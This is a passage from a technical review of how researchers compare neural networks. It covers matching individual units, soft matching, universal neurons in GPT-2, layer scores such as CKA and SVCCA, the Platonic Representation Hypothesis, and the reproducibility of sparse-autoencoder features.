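Matching units by their responses has the circularity problem described earlier. *Model Merging* (2026), a thesis on combining trained networks, describes an alternative that needs no data. This method reorders the units of one network, in all layers at once, so that its weights overlap as much as possible with the other network's. Similar responses in the matched units would then be a finding, because the matching doesn't use responses.

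People who merge networks also test a whole matching by reordering one network's units to match the other's and measuring the error along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Without reordering, the error usually rises along this line, even though both ends are good networks. *Model Merging* discusses a conjecture that this barrier comes mainly from the arbitrary order of the units, in which case the right reordering would remove it. But a barrier can remain even when the units are well aligned, because averaging the weights also disturbs the typical size of the activations. A low barrier is therefore good evidence for a matching, but a high one doesn't prove that the matching is wrong.

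### Units that share only a subspace

A unit without a single counterpart may still correspond to a combination of units. Suppose a unit's activity is the average of four uncorrelated units' activities in the other network, all with equal variance. Its correlation with each of them is 0.5, so it would count as unmatched by the criterion above, even though the four together predict it perfectly.

To look for such cases, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network as a weighted sum of the units in another. They penalized the size of the weights to push most of them to exactly zero. In the first layer, a moderate penalty did this while raising the average prediction error only from 0.170 to 0.172. With a somewhat stronger penalty, predicting a first-layer unit took an average of 4.7 units from the other network, and predicting a second-layer unit took 2.5.

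A third method, spectral clustering, matches groups of units in one network to groups in the other. It links the units of both networks in a graph according to their correlations, both within and between networks. The eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links give each unit coordinates that place strongly linked units close together, and an ordinary clustering algorithm then groups them. In one group, four units from the first network and three from the second all responded to green objects.

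Li and colleagues concluded that networks reliably learn some units but not others, and that groups of units span the same subspaces across networks even though the individual units differ. A subspace is all the vectors one can build from a given group of directions. They also concluded that the networks encode some properties in single units and spread others over a few.

The first conclusion rests on all five layers, but the evidence for shared subspaces comes mostly from the first two. In layers three to five, predictions were poor even without a penalty, when every unit in the other network could contribute, and Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether, for the 92% of fourth-layer units without a good partner, the other network spans the same subspace or has learned something else.

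### Layers of different widths

One-to-one matching requires two layers with the same number of units. Semi-matching doesn't, but it can give misleadingly high scores when a layer is wide. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) illustrates this with three small networks. X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, and Z has six units, copied from X and Y. Semi-matching gives a perfect score to X and Z and to Y and Z, although X and Y score zero.

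Their alternative treats matching as shipping goods between warehouses. Each of X's three units has a third of the goods to send, each of Z's six units can receive a sixth, and the method favors shipments between units that respond alike. The matching is "soft" because a unit may split its shipment. Each unit of X can send only half its goods to its copy in Z, because the copy is then full. The other half must go to units that came from Y, where the correlation is zero, so the score for X and Z is 0.5. For layers of equal width, the method reduces to the best one-to-one matching.

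Khosla and Williams used this score to test whether the units are special at all. Perhaps two networks learn the same subspace and divide it into axes at random, so that any partial matches are luck. In that case, rotating one network's axes shouldn't make the match worse. They picked a random rotation and applied it gradually, measuring the score along the way. (Rotation-blind layer scores such as CKA can't be used for this, since they would stay the same throughout.)

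The score was highest with the original axes and fell steadily as the rotation increased. This held for early and late layers of image classifiers trained from different seeds. It also held between two architectures, ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on two image collections.

These results are good evidence that training favours some axes over others. They are weaker evidence that individual neurons have counterparts in other networks, because rotation can lower the average match score even if only a few neurons match well. The difference between rotated and unrotated scores can also be very small, as de Varda and colleagues found for language models.

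A low soft-matching score is also ambiguous. Networks often represent more features than they have units because each unit takes part in several features, which interpretability researchers call superposition. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) argues that two networks can contain the same features in different arrangements of units, and that unit-level scores then understate their similarity.

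*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) extended soft matching to whole networks. The method assigns weighted matches between layers as well as between units, so one layer of a shallow network can correspond to several layers of a deep one. Shah and Khosla applied it to language models from the Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 families, using activations averaged within each of 2,552 prompts. The score is the average correlation between a unit's real activations and those reconstructed from its matches in the other model. It ranged from 0.383 to 0.558 across model pairs.

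Early layers matched early layers and late layers matched late ones, although the method doesn't require this. But when Shah and Khosla shuffled the layer pairings and kept the best unit matches within each new pair, the scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.05. A unit in one model apparently has a passable match in almost any layer of the other, so scores of this size don't identify specific counterparts.

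### From fifty shared concepts to a scaling law

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for common units in eight image models that differ in architecture, training method and task. Three generate images and five analyse them. The study used a generator to produce 1,600 images, ran the analysing models on them, and compared units by where in each image they were active. It kept pairs in which each unit was among the other's five nearest neighbours, then grouped units that did the same thing. This typically yielded around 50 shared concepts, including parts such as heads and hands, and simpler properties such as contours and the colour red.

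A count of mutual neighbours needs a baseline, because many can arise by chance. In a square table of unrelated random numbers with n rows, about n/2 entries will be the highest in both their row and their column. Real correlations don't behave like independent random numbers, so this is only an illustration. The figure of fifty concepts is also a count rather than a share, and the models have many thousands of units.

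The best source for the share of units that match across networks is *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues. They favoured recurrence by comparing five networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. They studied units in the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that apply a nonlinearity to each unit separately. For every unit in one network, they searched all layers of the other four for its most correlated unit, using 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text.

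Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the search after randomly mixing the units of each layer, which is approximately a rotation. A unit's "excess correlation" is its best correlation with a real unit minus its best correlation with a mixed one, averaged over the four other networks. If a unit's best correlations average 0.8 with real units and 0.25 with mixed ones, its excess is 0.55. They called a unit universal if its excess was above 0.5, and they acknowledge that this cut-off has no principled basis.

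About 1.3% of units qualified in both GPT2-medium (1,253 of 98,304) and Pythia-160M, compared with 4.16% in GPT2-small. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because subtracting the baseline makes the test stricter. Still, they are far lower than in the two fly brains, where nearly every neuron had a counterpart with a closely matching shape.

The few universal units are usually inactive and occasionally very active, whereas the activations of the other units roughly follow a bell curve. Most universal units have a clear interpretation. Some respond to a particular word, others to the previous word, the position in the text, or a topic such as places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, Gurnee and colleagues found a universal unit that responds to that letter. A unit with a good match in one of the other networks also tended to have a good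 match in the rest.

Many universal units have near-duplicates within their own network, including 105 units that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Matching such duplicates one-to-one across networks is partly arbitrary, so it may make more sense to treat them as members of one class. Cell types are also classes, and biologists don't expect each chandelier cell in one mouse to correspond to a particular cell in another.

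Gurnee and colleagues found something resembling a class in this sense by looking at units' outgoing weights instead of their responses. Some units mainly raise the probability of a coherent set of words, such as years, and others mainly lower it. The first kind becomes common after about the middle of the network, and the second kind predominates near the end. All five seeds of GPT2-medium show this pattern, although few of their units match individually. But these classes are very broad, more like excitatory and inhibitory neurons than fine cell types.

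*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal units, those that match across separately trained networks, during training. Under 5% of units were universal after 100,000 steps and nearly 6% after 300,000. In the deepest layers, more than 90% of units that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. Layers three to five were less stable.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared different model families at increasing sizes. They counted pairs of units that were each other's nearest neighbour. In language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters (40,000 to 2 million MLP units), the number of pairs grew as a power of the number of units, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. Vision models followed the same rule.

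With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many units has only about 10 times as many matched units, so the matched share is about a fifth as large. Untrained networks produced few pairs and no trend with size, so the growth isn't a side effect of searching through more units. A pair may still be a weak match, since two units can be nearest neighbours without being highly correlated.

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as the result of features competing for units. A network has more features than units, so it gives the most important features a unit each and mixes the rest. A unit devoted to one feature looks the same in every network, but each network mixes the less important features in its own way. A larger network has room for more dedicated units, but the number of mixed features grows faster. If they are right, matched units should become more selective with scale while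 the others lag behind, and Dravid and colleagues found that they do. Their model assumes that feature importance falls off as a power law, which is plausible, but they did not measure this directly.

### Why units should line up at all

Khosla and Williams suggest that units are special because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned this idea into a theorem. It concerns pre-activations, the sums that units compute before ReLU or another nonlinearity, and needs three definitions:

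- Two networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) turns A's pre-activations into B's for every input of the task. Different pre-activations in A must stay different in B.
- They are strongly aligned if this map pairs every unit in A with its own unit in B, and the pre-activations within each pair differ only by a non-zero factor.
- A ReLU unit is used if the inputs of the task push its pre-activation both above and below zero, and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight.

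If A and B are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, then every used unit in the earlier layer of A has its own counterpart in B. The proof also assumes that no two units in the same network switch on at the same boundary. This strict match between units is surprising because weak alignment is only a loose resemblance between whole layers.

Two units are enough to see why. Suppose B's pre-activations are A's after a rotation by 45 degrees. If A has (z₁, z₂), then B has (z₁ − z₂, z₁ + z₂), leaving out a constant factor that makes no difference here. The networks are weakly aligned at this layer, since a rotation is an affine map. Now take three inputs for which A's pre-activations move in equal steps:

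| A before ReLU | A after ReLU | B before ReLU | B after ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |

After ReLU, A's activations still move in equal steps of (1, 0). B's move first by (0, 1) and then by (1, 1), because its first unit switches on halfway. An affine map turns equal steps into equal steps, so none can turn A's activations into B's.

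The next layer can't undo this either. Suppose B's next layer multiplies the two units by the weight vectors w₁ and w₂. Its pre-activations then change first by w₂ and then by w₁ + w₂. These steps are equal only if w₁ is zero, meaning that B doesn't use its first unit. The pre-activations in A's next layer change in equal steps whatever its weights are. So if B uses both units, the rotation destroys weak alignment one layer later.

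The general proof uses the same idea. A used ReLU unit puts a bend in the layer's output wherever its pre-activation crosses zero. An affine map can't create or remove a bend, so the bends in A and B must lie in the same places. Two affine functions that are zero in the same places differ only by a constant factor, so each unit in A can be paired with a unit in B.

Yamins and Nayebi relate the fraction of units that must have counterparts to the difficulty of the task. Let m be the smallest number of used units with which any network of the given design can reach a certain accuracy, and let d be the number of units in A's layer. If A reaches that accuracy, at least a fraction m/d of its units must have counterparts. For example, if the layer has 512 units and the task requires at least 384 of them, at least 75% must have counterparts.

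The theorem assumes weak alignment at both layers and doesn't explain where that alignment comes from. A second theorem addresses this for minimal networks, which contain no redundant units. If two such networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, they are, with rare exceptions, strongly aligned at the layer before it. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn.

### From the theorem to language models

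Real networks are never exactly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also proved approximate versions, in which weak alignment with small errors still forces most used units to match approximately. How small the errors have to be depends on constants that they didn't calculate. Without these constants, the theorem gives no numerical prediction for any real network, and a low share of matched units can't refute it.

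Some evidence suggests that weak alignment is a reasonable starting point for image classifiers. Yamins and Nayebi cite an experiment in which AlexNet-like networks with different seeds were close to affinely aligned before each nonlinearity and much less so after it. This may help explain why Li and colleagues, who predicted activations after ReLU, had so little success in the later layers.

The assumption that the task needs most of the units is harder to defend. Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d is probably moderate or high in practice. A huge number of weights doesn't by itself make a layer's units redundant, and larger language models keep getting better, which suggests that they use the extra capacity. Predicting text is also a broad task. But nobody has measured m for a language model, and Yamins and Nayebi say that measuring it would take experiments such as pruning units or retraining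 narrower networks.

The evidence from GPT-2 suggests some redundancy. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate units, although very few have nearly identical weights, and the duplicates may respond differently to rare inputs. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* also reports that deleting all the non-universal units changed the model's predictions very little. Taken at face value, this means about 94% of the units together contribute little to the predictions. Someone should replicate such a strong claim before others build on it. If it held up, m/d would be small and the theorem would guarantee few matches.

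The trend with scale is also the opposite of what one would naively expect from the theorem. Yamins and Nayebi suggest treating m/d as a rough proxy for a model's performance, in which case better models should have a larger share of matched units. Dravid and colleagues found the reverse. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models they compared came from different families, were trained on different data, and were probably not close to affinely aligned.

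The theorem can't extend to the residual stream. The stream has no unit-by-unit nonlinearity of its own, so it lacks the bends the proof depends on. Yamins and Nayebi show that rotating the stream of an idealised transformer and adjusting the weights to match, as described earlier, produces a second version that is perfectly weakly aligned with the first, even though in general none of their residual coordinates match.

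Other parts of a transformer can still have counterparts. Units in the MLP layers have their own nonlinearity, so the theorem applies to them if the other conditions hold. The proofs cover ReLU and a smooth relative called softplus. GPT-2 uses GELU, another smooth function, and Yamins and Nayebi expect the argument to extend to it. An attention head, the component that moves information between positions in a text, can match as a whole in the positions it attends to and what it outputs, but its internal coordinates can't match, because one can change them without affecting either. Yamins and Nayebi use this distinction to reinterpret a negative result for vision transformers, in which researchers had looked for matching axes in the residual stream.

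Gurnee and colleagues compared the MLP layers of GPT-2 networks with the same design and training data, and still found that about 96% to 99% of units fell short of their matching threshold. The choice of layer and differences in design or data therefore can't explain the lack of matches. If superposition is the reason, as Dravid and colleagues propose, the missing counterparts may be directions that span many units, which pairing single units would not find.

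## What can CKA and SVCCA show about units?

Researchers can find shared structure that spans many units by comparing whole layers. They run the same inputs through both networks and calculate a single score for how similar the two layers are, without matching individual units. SVCCA and CKA are the best-known of these scores. A high score can show that two layers are comparable, but it can't be used to identify a type of unit in either layer.

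### SVCCA and projection weighting

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, describe a unit by its list of responses to a fixed set of inputs. They treat each list as a vector, and a layer as the subspace that its units' vectors span. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) compares two layers in two steps:

1. Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which each layer's activations vary most. Researchers keep enough of these to account for 99% of the variance and drop the rest, which Raghu and colleagues regard as mostly noise.
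2. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes a weighted sum of the directions left in one layer and a weighted sum of those left in the other, and chooses the weights so that the two sums correlate as highly as possible across the inputs. This gives the first correlation, ρ₁. It then looks for the next-best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the ones already found, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left.

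The score is the average of these correlations, (ρ₁ + … + ρ_c)/c, where c is the number of directions in the smaller layer.

A weighted sum can mix any number of units, so the method treats a unit's axis like any other direction. Reordering the units, rotating the layer or stretching some of its directions leaves the score unchanged, as long as step 1 keeps the same subspace. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so its weights can undo any such change.

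Raghu and colleagues first used SVCCA on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In a layer with 512 units, the top 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. Keeping 100 well-chosen units was worse than keeping the best 20 directions, which suggests that these directions involve at least five units each on average. They also compared layers during training with their final state and found that the layers nearest the input settled first. They therefore proposed "freeze training", which saves computation by not updating these layers once they have settled.

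A plain average of the correlations gives every direction the same weight, even the unimportant ones. If two networks share 20 important directions and have 80 unimportant ones that are unrelated, the average is only 0.2. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) found signs of this in practice. Many of the correlations between a layer during training and its final state kept changing well after the network's accuracy had levelled off.

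Their alternative, projection-weighted CCA, gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity. If hᵢ is the list of values that direction i takes across the inputs, and zⱼ is the list of unit j's responses, the weight of direction i is

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|,

rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. The similarity score is then Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ. (Morcos and colleagues report one minus this number, as a distance.)

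Morcos and colleagues used projection-weighted CCA, a variant of SVCCA, to compare five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and five trained with randomly shuffled labels, which they could fit only by memorising. In the later layers, the networks with correct labels resembled one another more than the memorising networks did. The memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to the networks with correct labels. Morcos and colleagues also found that wider networks are more alike, and that 200 networks with the same design but different seeds and learning rates fell into five clusters.

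### CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object to any score that stays the same under every invertible linear transformation. Such a score is uninformative when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. For example, if two layers each have four units with linearly independent responses to four inputs, an invertible matrix maps one layer's activations onto the other's, so every such pair gets the same score. They also think a score should change when some directions in a layer are stretched more than others, since networks trained from different seeds tend to have similar high-variance directions, which largely determine the distances between inputs.

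CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures how well two networks' tables of input similarities match. To make each table, researchers take the dot product of the network's activation vectors for every pair of inputs. Neuroscientists use tables like these to compare brain areas, individuals and species because the method doesn't require matched neurons.

The linear version, which Kornblith and colleagues mostly use, has a simple formula. Let X and Y be the two activation tables, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Then

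CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix YᵀX contains the dot product of every unit in one network with every unit in the other. So the calculation does include all the unit-to-unit comparisons, but it squares them and adds them up, which discards the information about which pairs were similar.

Kornblith and colleagues list which changes leave each score the same:

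| Score | Reordering the units | Rotating the layer | Stretching some directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVCCA | Same | Same | Same, if step 1 keeps the same subspace |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Can change |

Projection-weighted CCA is sensitive to rotation because its weights are sums over individual units. These weights only affect how much each direction counts and don't pair any units. Reordering units is a special case of rotation, sometimes combined with a reflection, so a score that is unaffected by all rotations and reflections is also unaffected by the arbitrary order of the units, but it also misses many other changes, including rotations that mix units together.

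One early use of CKA was to find unnecessary layers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of an image classifier eight times and found that more than half of the resulting network was very similar to its last layer. They confirmed this by training simple classifiers on each layer's activations and finding that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. CKA also showed that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, have similar early layers but different later ones.

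### Two units and a rotation

A small example makes clear what these scores leave out. Network A has two units, which respond (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) to four inputs. Network B has the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, so its units compute (A1 − A2)/√2 and (A1 + A2)/√2:

| Input | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
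| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The dot product of A1 with B1 is 1.41 + 1.41 ≈ 2.83, and the other three cross-products are also 2.83 or −2.83. Each has a square of 8, so the numerator of CKA, which is the sum of the four squares, is 32. Within each network, a unit's dot product with itself is 4 and with the other unit is 0, so ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both √32. Their product, the denominator, is 32, so CKA is 1. SVCCA is also 1, because weighted sums of B1 and B2 reproduce A1 and A2 exactly.

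Each unit's vector has length 2, so the correlation between a unit in A and a unit in B is 2.83/4 = 0.71, except for A2 and B1, where it is −0.71. A1 has no best match because it correlates equally with B1 and B2.

Conversely, CKA can fall below 1 even when every unit has a perfect counterpart. If network B has the same two units as A, except that the first responds twice as strongly, CKA falls to 0.86. Li and colleagues found differences in strength like this between similar units.

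CKA can also be high when two layers share very little. Suppose each network has eleven mutually uncorrelated units. One unit, with a variance of 10, is identical in both networks, and the other ten, with a variance of 1 each, are unrelated across networks. CKA gives each direction a weight that depends on its variance in both networks, so the shared unit dominates the score:

| Network B compared with A | Best unit correlations | SVCCA | Projection-weighted CCA | CKA |
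| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same two units, rotated | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same two units, one doubled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| One strong unit shared, ten unrelated | 1 for one unit, 0 for ten | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.91 |

Something like the last row seems to happen in real networks. Kornblith and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds and found that their next-to-last layers, which have 64 units, shared about ten directions, matching the number of classes. A feature that is rarely active usually adds little variance, so two networks could differ in hundreds of such features with hardly any effect on CKA.

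Layer scores can provide evidence about units in one indirect way. If two layers of equal width have canonical correlations of 1 in every direction, they are weakly aligned on the inputs tested. If this holds before the nonlinearity at two adjacent layers, Yamins and Nayebi's theorem applies. But real scores fall short of 1, and the rotated pair shows that a high score at a single layer would not be enough.

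### How high a score chance produces

Unrelated layers can have a CKA of 0.5, which could be mistaken for moderate agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger models can get higher scores without being more alike.

Width can raise CKA even between unrelated layers. For random, unrelated activations in two layers of d units each, CKA on n inputs is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.09 for 100 units, 0.5 for 1,000 units and 0.8 for 4,000. This happens because random vectors with many coordinates are almost perpendicular to one another. In a wide enough layer, each input is therefore similar only to itself, so the two layers' tables of similarities between inputs agree regardless of what the networks have learned. Gröger and colleagues prove that width also inflates CKA when the layers do share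 something. For a fixed number of inputs and a fixed degree of true similarity, CKA in their model approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

SVCCA's chance level depends little on width, because SVCCA first reduces each layer to a few main directions. Projection-weighted CCA approaches its maximum once there are about as many units as inputs.

The other reason is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144, so deeper models look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

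To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues work out what the whole procedure would produce by chance:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the inputs in one model, so that its activations for one input line up with the other model's activations for a different input. Use the same shuffle in all its layers, recalculate every score and again keep the highest.
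3. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if it is below τ.

Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.375, and a large pair scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Both corrected scores are 0.2, so the apparent increase came from size alone.

The shuffle tests only for some relation between the models' responses to the same inputs, not for a specific one such as shared units. Even with a corrected score of 1, the responses could differ by a rotation.

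### Do models converge on one representation?

This correction matters for *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks with different designs, training goals and kinds of data are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind their data. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

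The main evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is a comparison of nearest neighbours. For each input, the paper lists the ten other inputs with the most similar activations in each of two models, then calculates the share of inputs that appear in both lists. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. The paper also compares language models with image models by giving the language model a caption and the image model the matching picture. Better language models shared more neighbours with the image models.

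That agreement reached only 0.16 out of 1. With 1,024 inputs, chance is about 0.01 for a single pair of layers, so 0.16 is well above that, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference between the models. Part of the gap probably comes from the captions, since longer, more detailed ones gave higher scores.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of language and image models and applied their correction. They then asked how closely each score tracked the ability of the language model:

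| Score | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared neighbours (ten per input) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

After the correction, better models still tended to agree more on which inputs were neighbours, but the same trend for the overall arrangement of inputs was much weaker. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, though the corrected CKA scores no longer rose steadily with scale. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other.

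The correction weakens the original case less than it may seem to, because Huh and colleagues never relied much on CKA. They tried it first, found only a very weak trend, and switched to comparing each input's nearest neighbours. Their hypothesis is still broader than that evidence, since two models can give every input the same nearest neighbours and still differ in all the larger distances between inputs.

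Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the negative half of the result. They show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove CKA's trend, and conclude that overall convergence is still an open question. Their objection seems to matter, because the version of CKA in the table's middle row already allows for width, yet its correlation with ability also disappeared. The loss must therefore come largely from how the correction handles the choice of layers.

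Even complete convergence, as Huh and colleagues define it, would not guarantee matching units. They define a representation by the dot products between the network's vectors for different inputs, and rotating those vectors changes the activations of individual units but preserves the dot products.

### Neighbours without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA is global and also depends on how similar they are. Either change could explain the difference in results.

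To separate the two, they built a global score that ignores distances. For each model, they connected all 1,024 inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the set of 1,023 links that joins every input with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models have in common. After the same correction, this score also rose with model ability, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour score.

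You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related at both scales. But the tree used to measure global structure also reflects local structure. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and one link can serve at most two inputs, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbours. Some of the agreement between the two scores therefore follows from how the tree is constructed. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

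They then added distances to both scores by giving a shared neighbour or link less weight the more the corresponding distance differed between the two models. Under a fairly strict setting, a 1% difference cuts the weight to about 37%, and a 10% difference cuts it to almost nothing. The local and global scores fell to 5.8% and 5.5% of their original values. A large drop is unsurprising, because few people would expect distances in a language model and an image model to match to within 1%. The scores also rose less consistently with model ability as the setting became stricter, which is more informative than the drop. You and colleagues tested this with rank correlations, which don't shrink merely because all the scores do.

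So the models agree on relations between inputs better than on exact distances. This agreement is less useful for finding units, because we can infer even less about a layer's axes from which captions are neighbours than from all the dot products.

### Five language models in one space

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tried to line up the activations of five small language models directly. Four are transformers from different organisations. The fifth, Mamba, has no attention and compresses the preceding text into a state of fixed size. Gabriel and colleagues wrote 200 short texts in ten categories, including facts, questions, nonsense and computer code, and later wrote another 200 to repeat the tests.

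They averaged each model's activations over the words of a text, reduced them to 100 main directions, and rotated each model's directions towards the average of all five. They tested the rotations on texts they had not used to find them. Given one model's position for a text, they found the nearest of 32 positions from another model and checked whether it belonged to the same text. At the final layer, it did 91% of the time on one set and 93% on the other, compared with 3% by chance. These figures are for the eight categories other than code and foreign-language text. Separate linear maps between each pair of models did worse, at 82% and 85%.

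The method failed in several places:

- In the middle layers, the rotations found the right text only 26% to 40% of the time, while the linear maps managed 56% to 67%.
- On new kinds of content, with ten texts to choose from, accuracy was 90% for commands and lists but 30% for mathematical expressions and 24% for text dense with symbols.
- Pairwise maps fitted without code or foreign-language text did poorly on both, at 29% to 36%. Including these categories when fitting the rotations raised the shared space's accuracy on them from 45% to 84%.
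- Gabriel and colleagues also tried to use the space to choose the best model for each question, and never beat simply using the strongest model every time.

The failure in the middle layers is the most relevant here. The linear maps show that the models share information in those layers, but a rotation alone doesn't align their activations. The final layer is a special case because all five models use it to predict the next word of the same text, which could make their activations similar even if they reach the prediction in different ways.

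The models are small, with one to two billion parameters, and Gabriel and colleagues wrote all the test texts themselves. Picking one text out of 32 is fairly easy, and rough agreement between the models can be enough to do it. Because the method rotates each model's directions, even perfect accuracy would not show that any single unit in one model matches a unit in another.

A question's position in a shared space can seem to predict whether a model will answer it correctly when it only reveals what kind of question it is. Pythia, one of the models, got all 24 arithmetic questions wrong and 21 of 24 factual questions right, so a position that distinguished arithmetic from factual questions also seemed to predict Pythia's accuracy. Among the factual questions alone, Gabriel and colleagues detected no effect of position, though with only three wrong answers they might have missed a real effect.

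### Choosing which layers to compare

Layer scores are still useful for deciding where to look for matching units. Kornblith and colleagues tested this with ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier that differed only in their random seed. For each layer in one copy, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. With CKA, it was 99.3% of the time, compared with 9.9% to 15.1% for SVCCA, depending on how they averaged the correlations, and 11.1% for projection-weighted CCA. CKA also gave sensible results for networks of different depths, where the extra layers of a deeper network seemed to fit between those of a shallower one.

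Unit matching can't easily show which layers correspond, since Shah and Khosla's unit-matching scores barely fell when they shuffled the layer pairings. Searching every layer for each unit's best match also makes chance matches more likely. It makes sense to choose the layers first, using more inputs than units and correcting for chance, and then match units or features within them.

It is less certain how well this works for language models. Kornblith and colleagues also tested transformers trained to translate text. All the scores identified layers better than chance, but CKA was no longer far ahead. Gabriel and colleagues compared layers of the five language models at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model. But these models have 17 to 49 layers and may not reach the same stage of processing at the same relative depth, so some of the poor results in the middle layers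 may come from comparing the wrong layers.

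## Do sparse-autoencoder features reappear when the autoencoder is retrained?

Retraining an SAE on the same network with a different seed is a useful check before looking for its features in another network. Because the network stays fixed, this tests how reliably SAEs find the same features. If many features fail to reappear, a missing match between two networks is poor evidence that the networks differ.

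### Two SAEs on one network

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the SAE's random seed. Most were TopK SAEs, which keep the k strongest features for each input and set the rest to zero.

Every feature has a decoder direction and an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active. Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

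Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

The matched pairs fall into a high-similarity group and a low-similarity group, so a cut-off between them makes sense. In a blog post on an earlier version of the work, EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reports that a cut-off of 0.7 excludes more than 99% of the features for which the two matchings disagree. The same post gives the overlap as 53% for SAEs of the same size on the same layer of Pythia-160M, so the exact percentage for one pair of SAEs is not very informative.

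The share of features without a partner falls slowly as more SAEs are trained. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still had no partner in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve that levels off above zero fits the trend better than one that falls to zero. If that holds beyond nine SAEs, some features would have no partner however many SAEs one trained.

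Many unmatched features still look meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activate it, then tested whether the description predicted which other texts would activate the feature. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was matched with in the other SAE had a similarity to it of 0.10 and an unrelated description. Anyone who had trained only the second SAE would probably have missed this feature.

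### How good a match is a cosine of 0.7?

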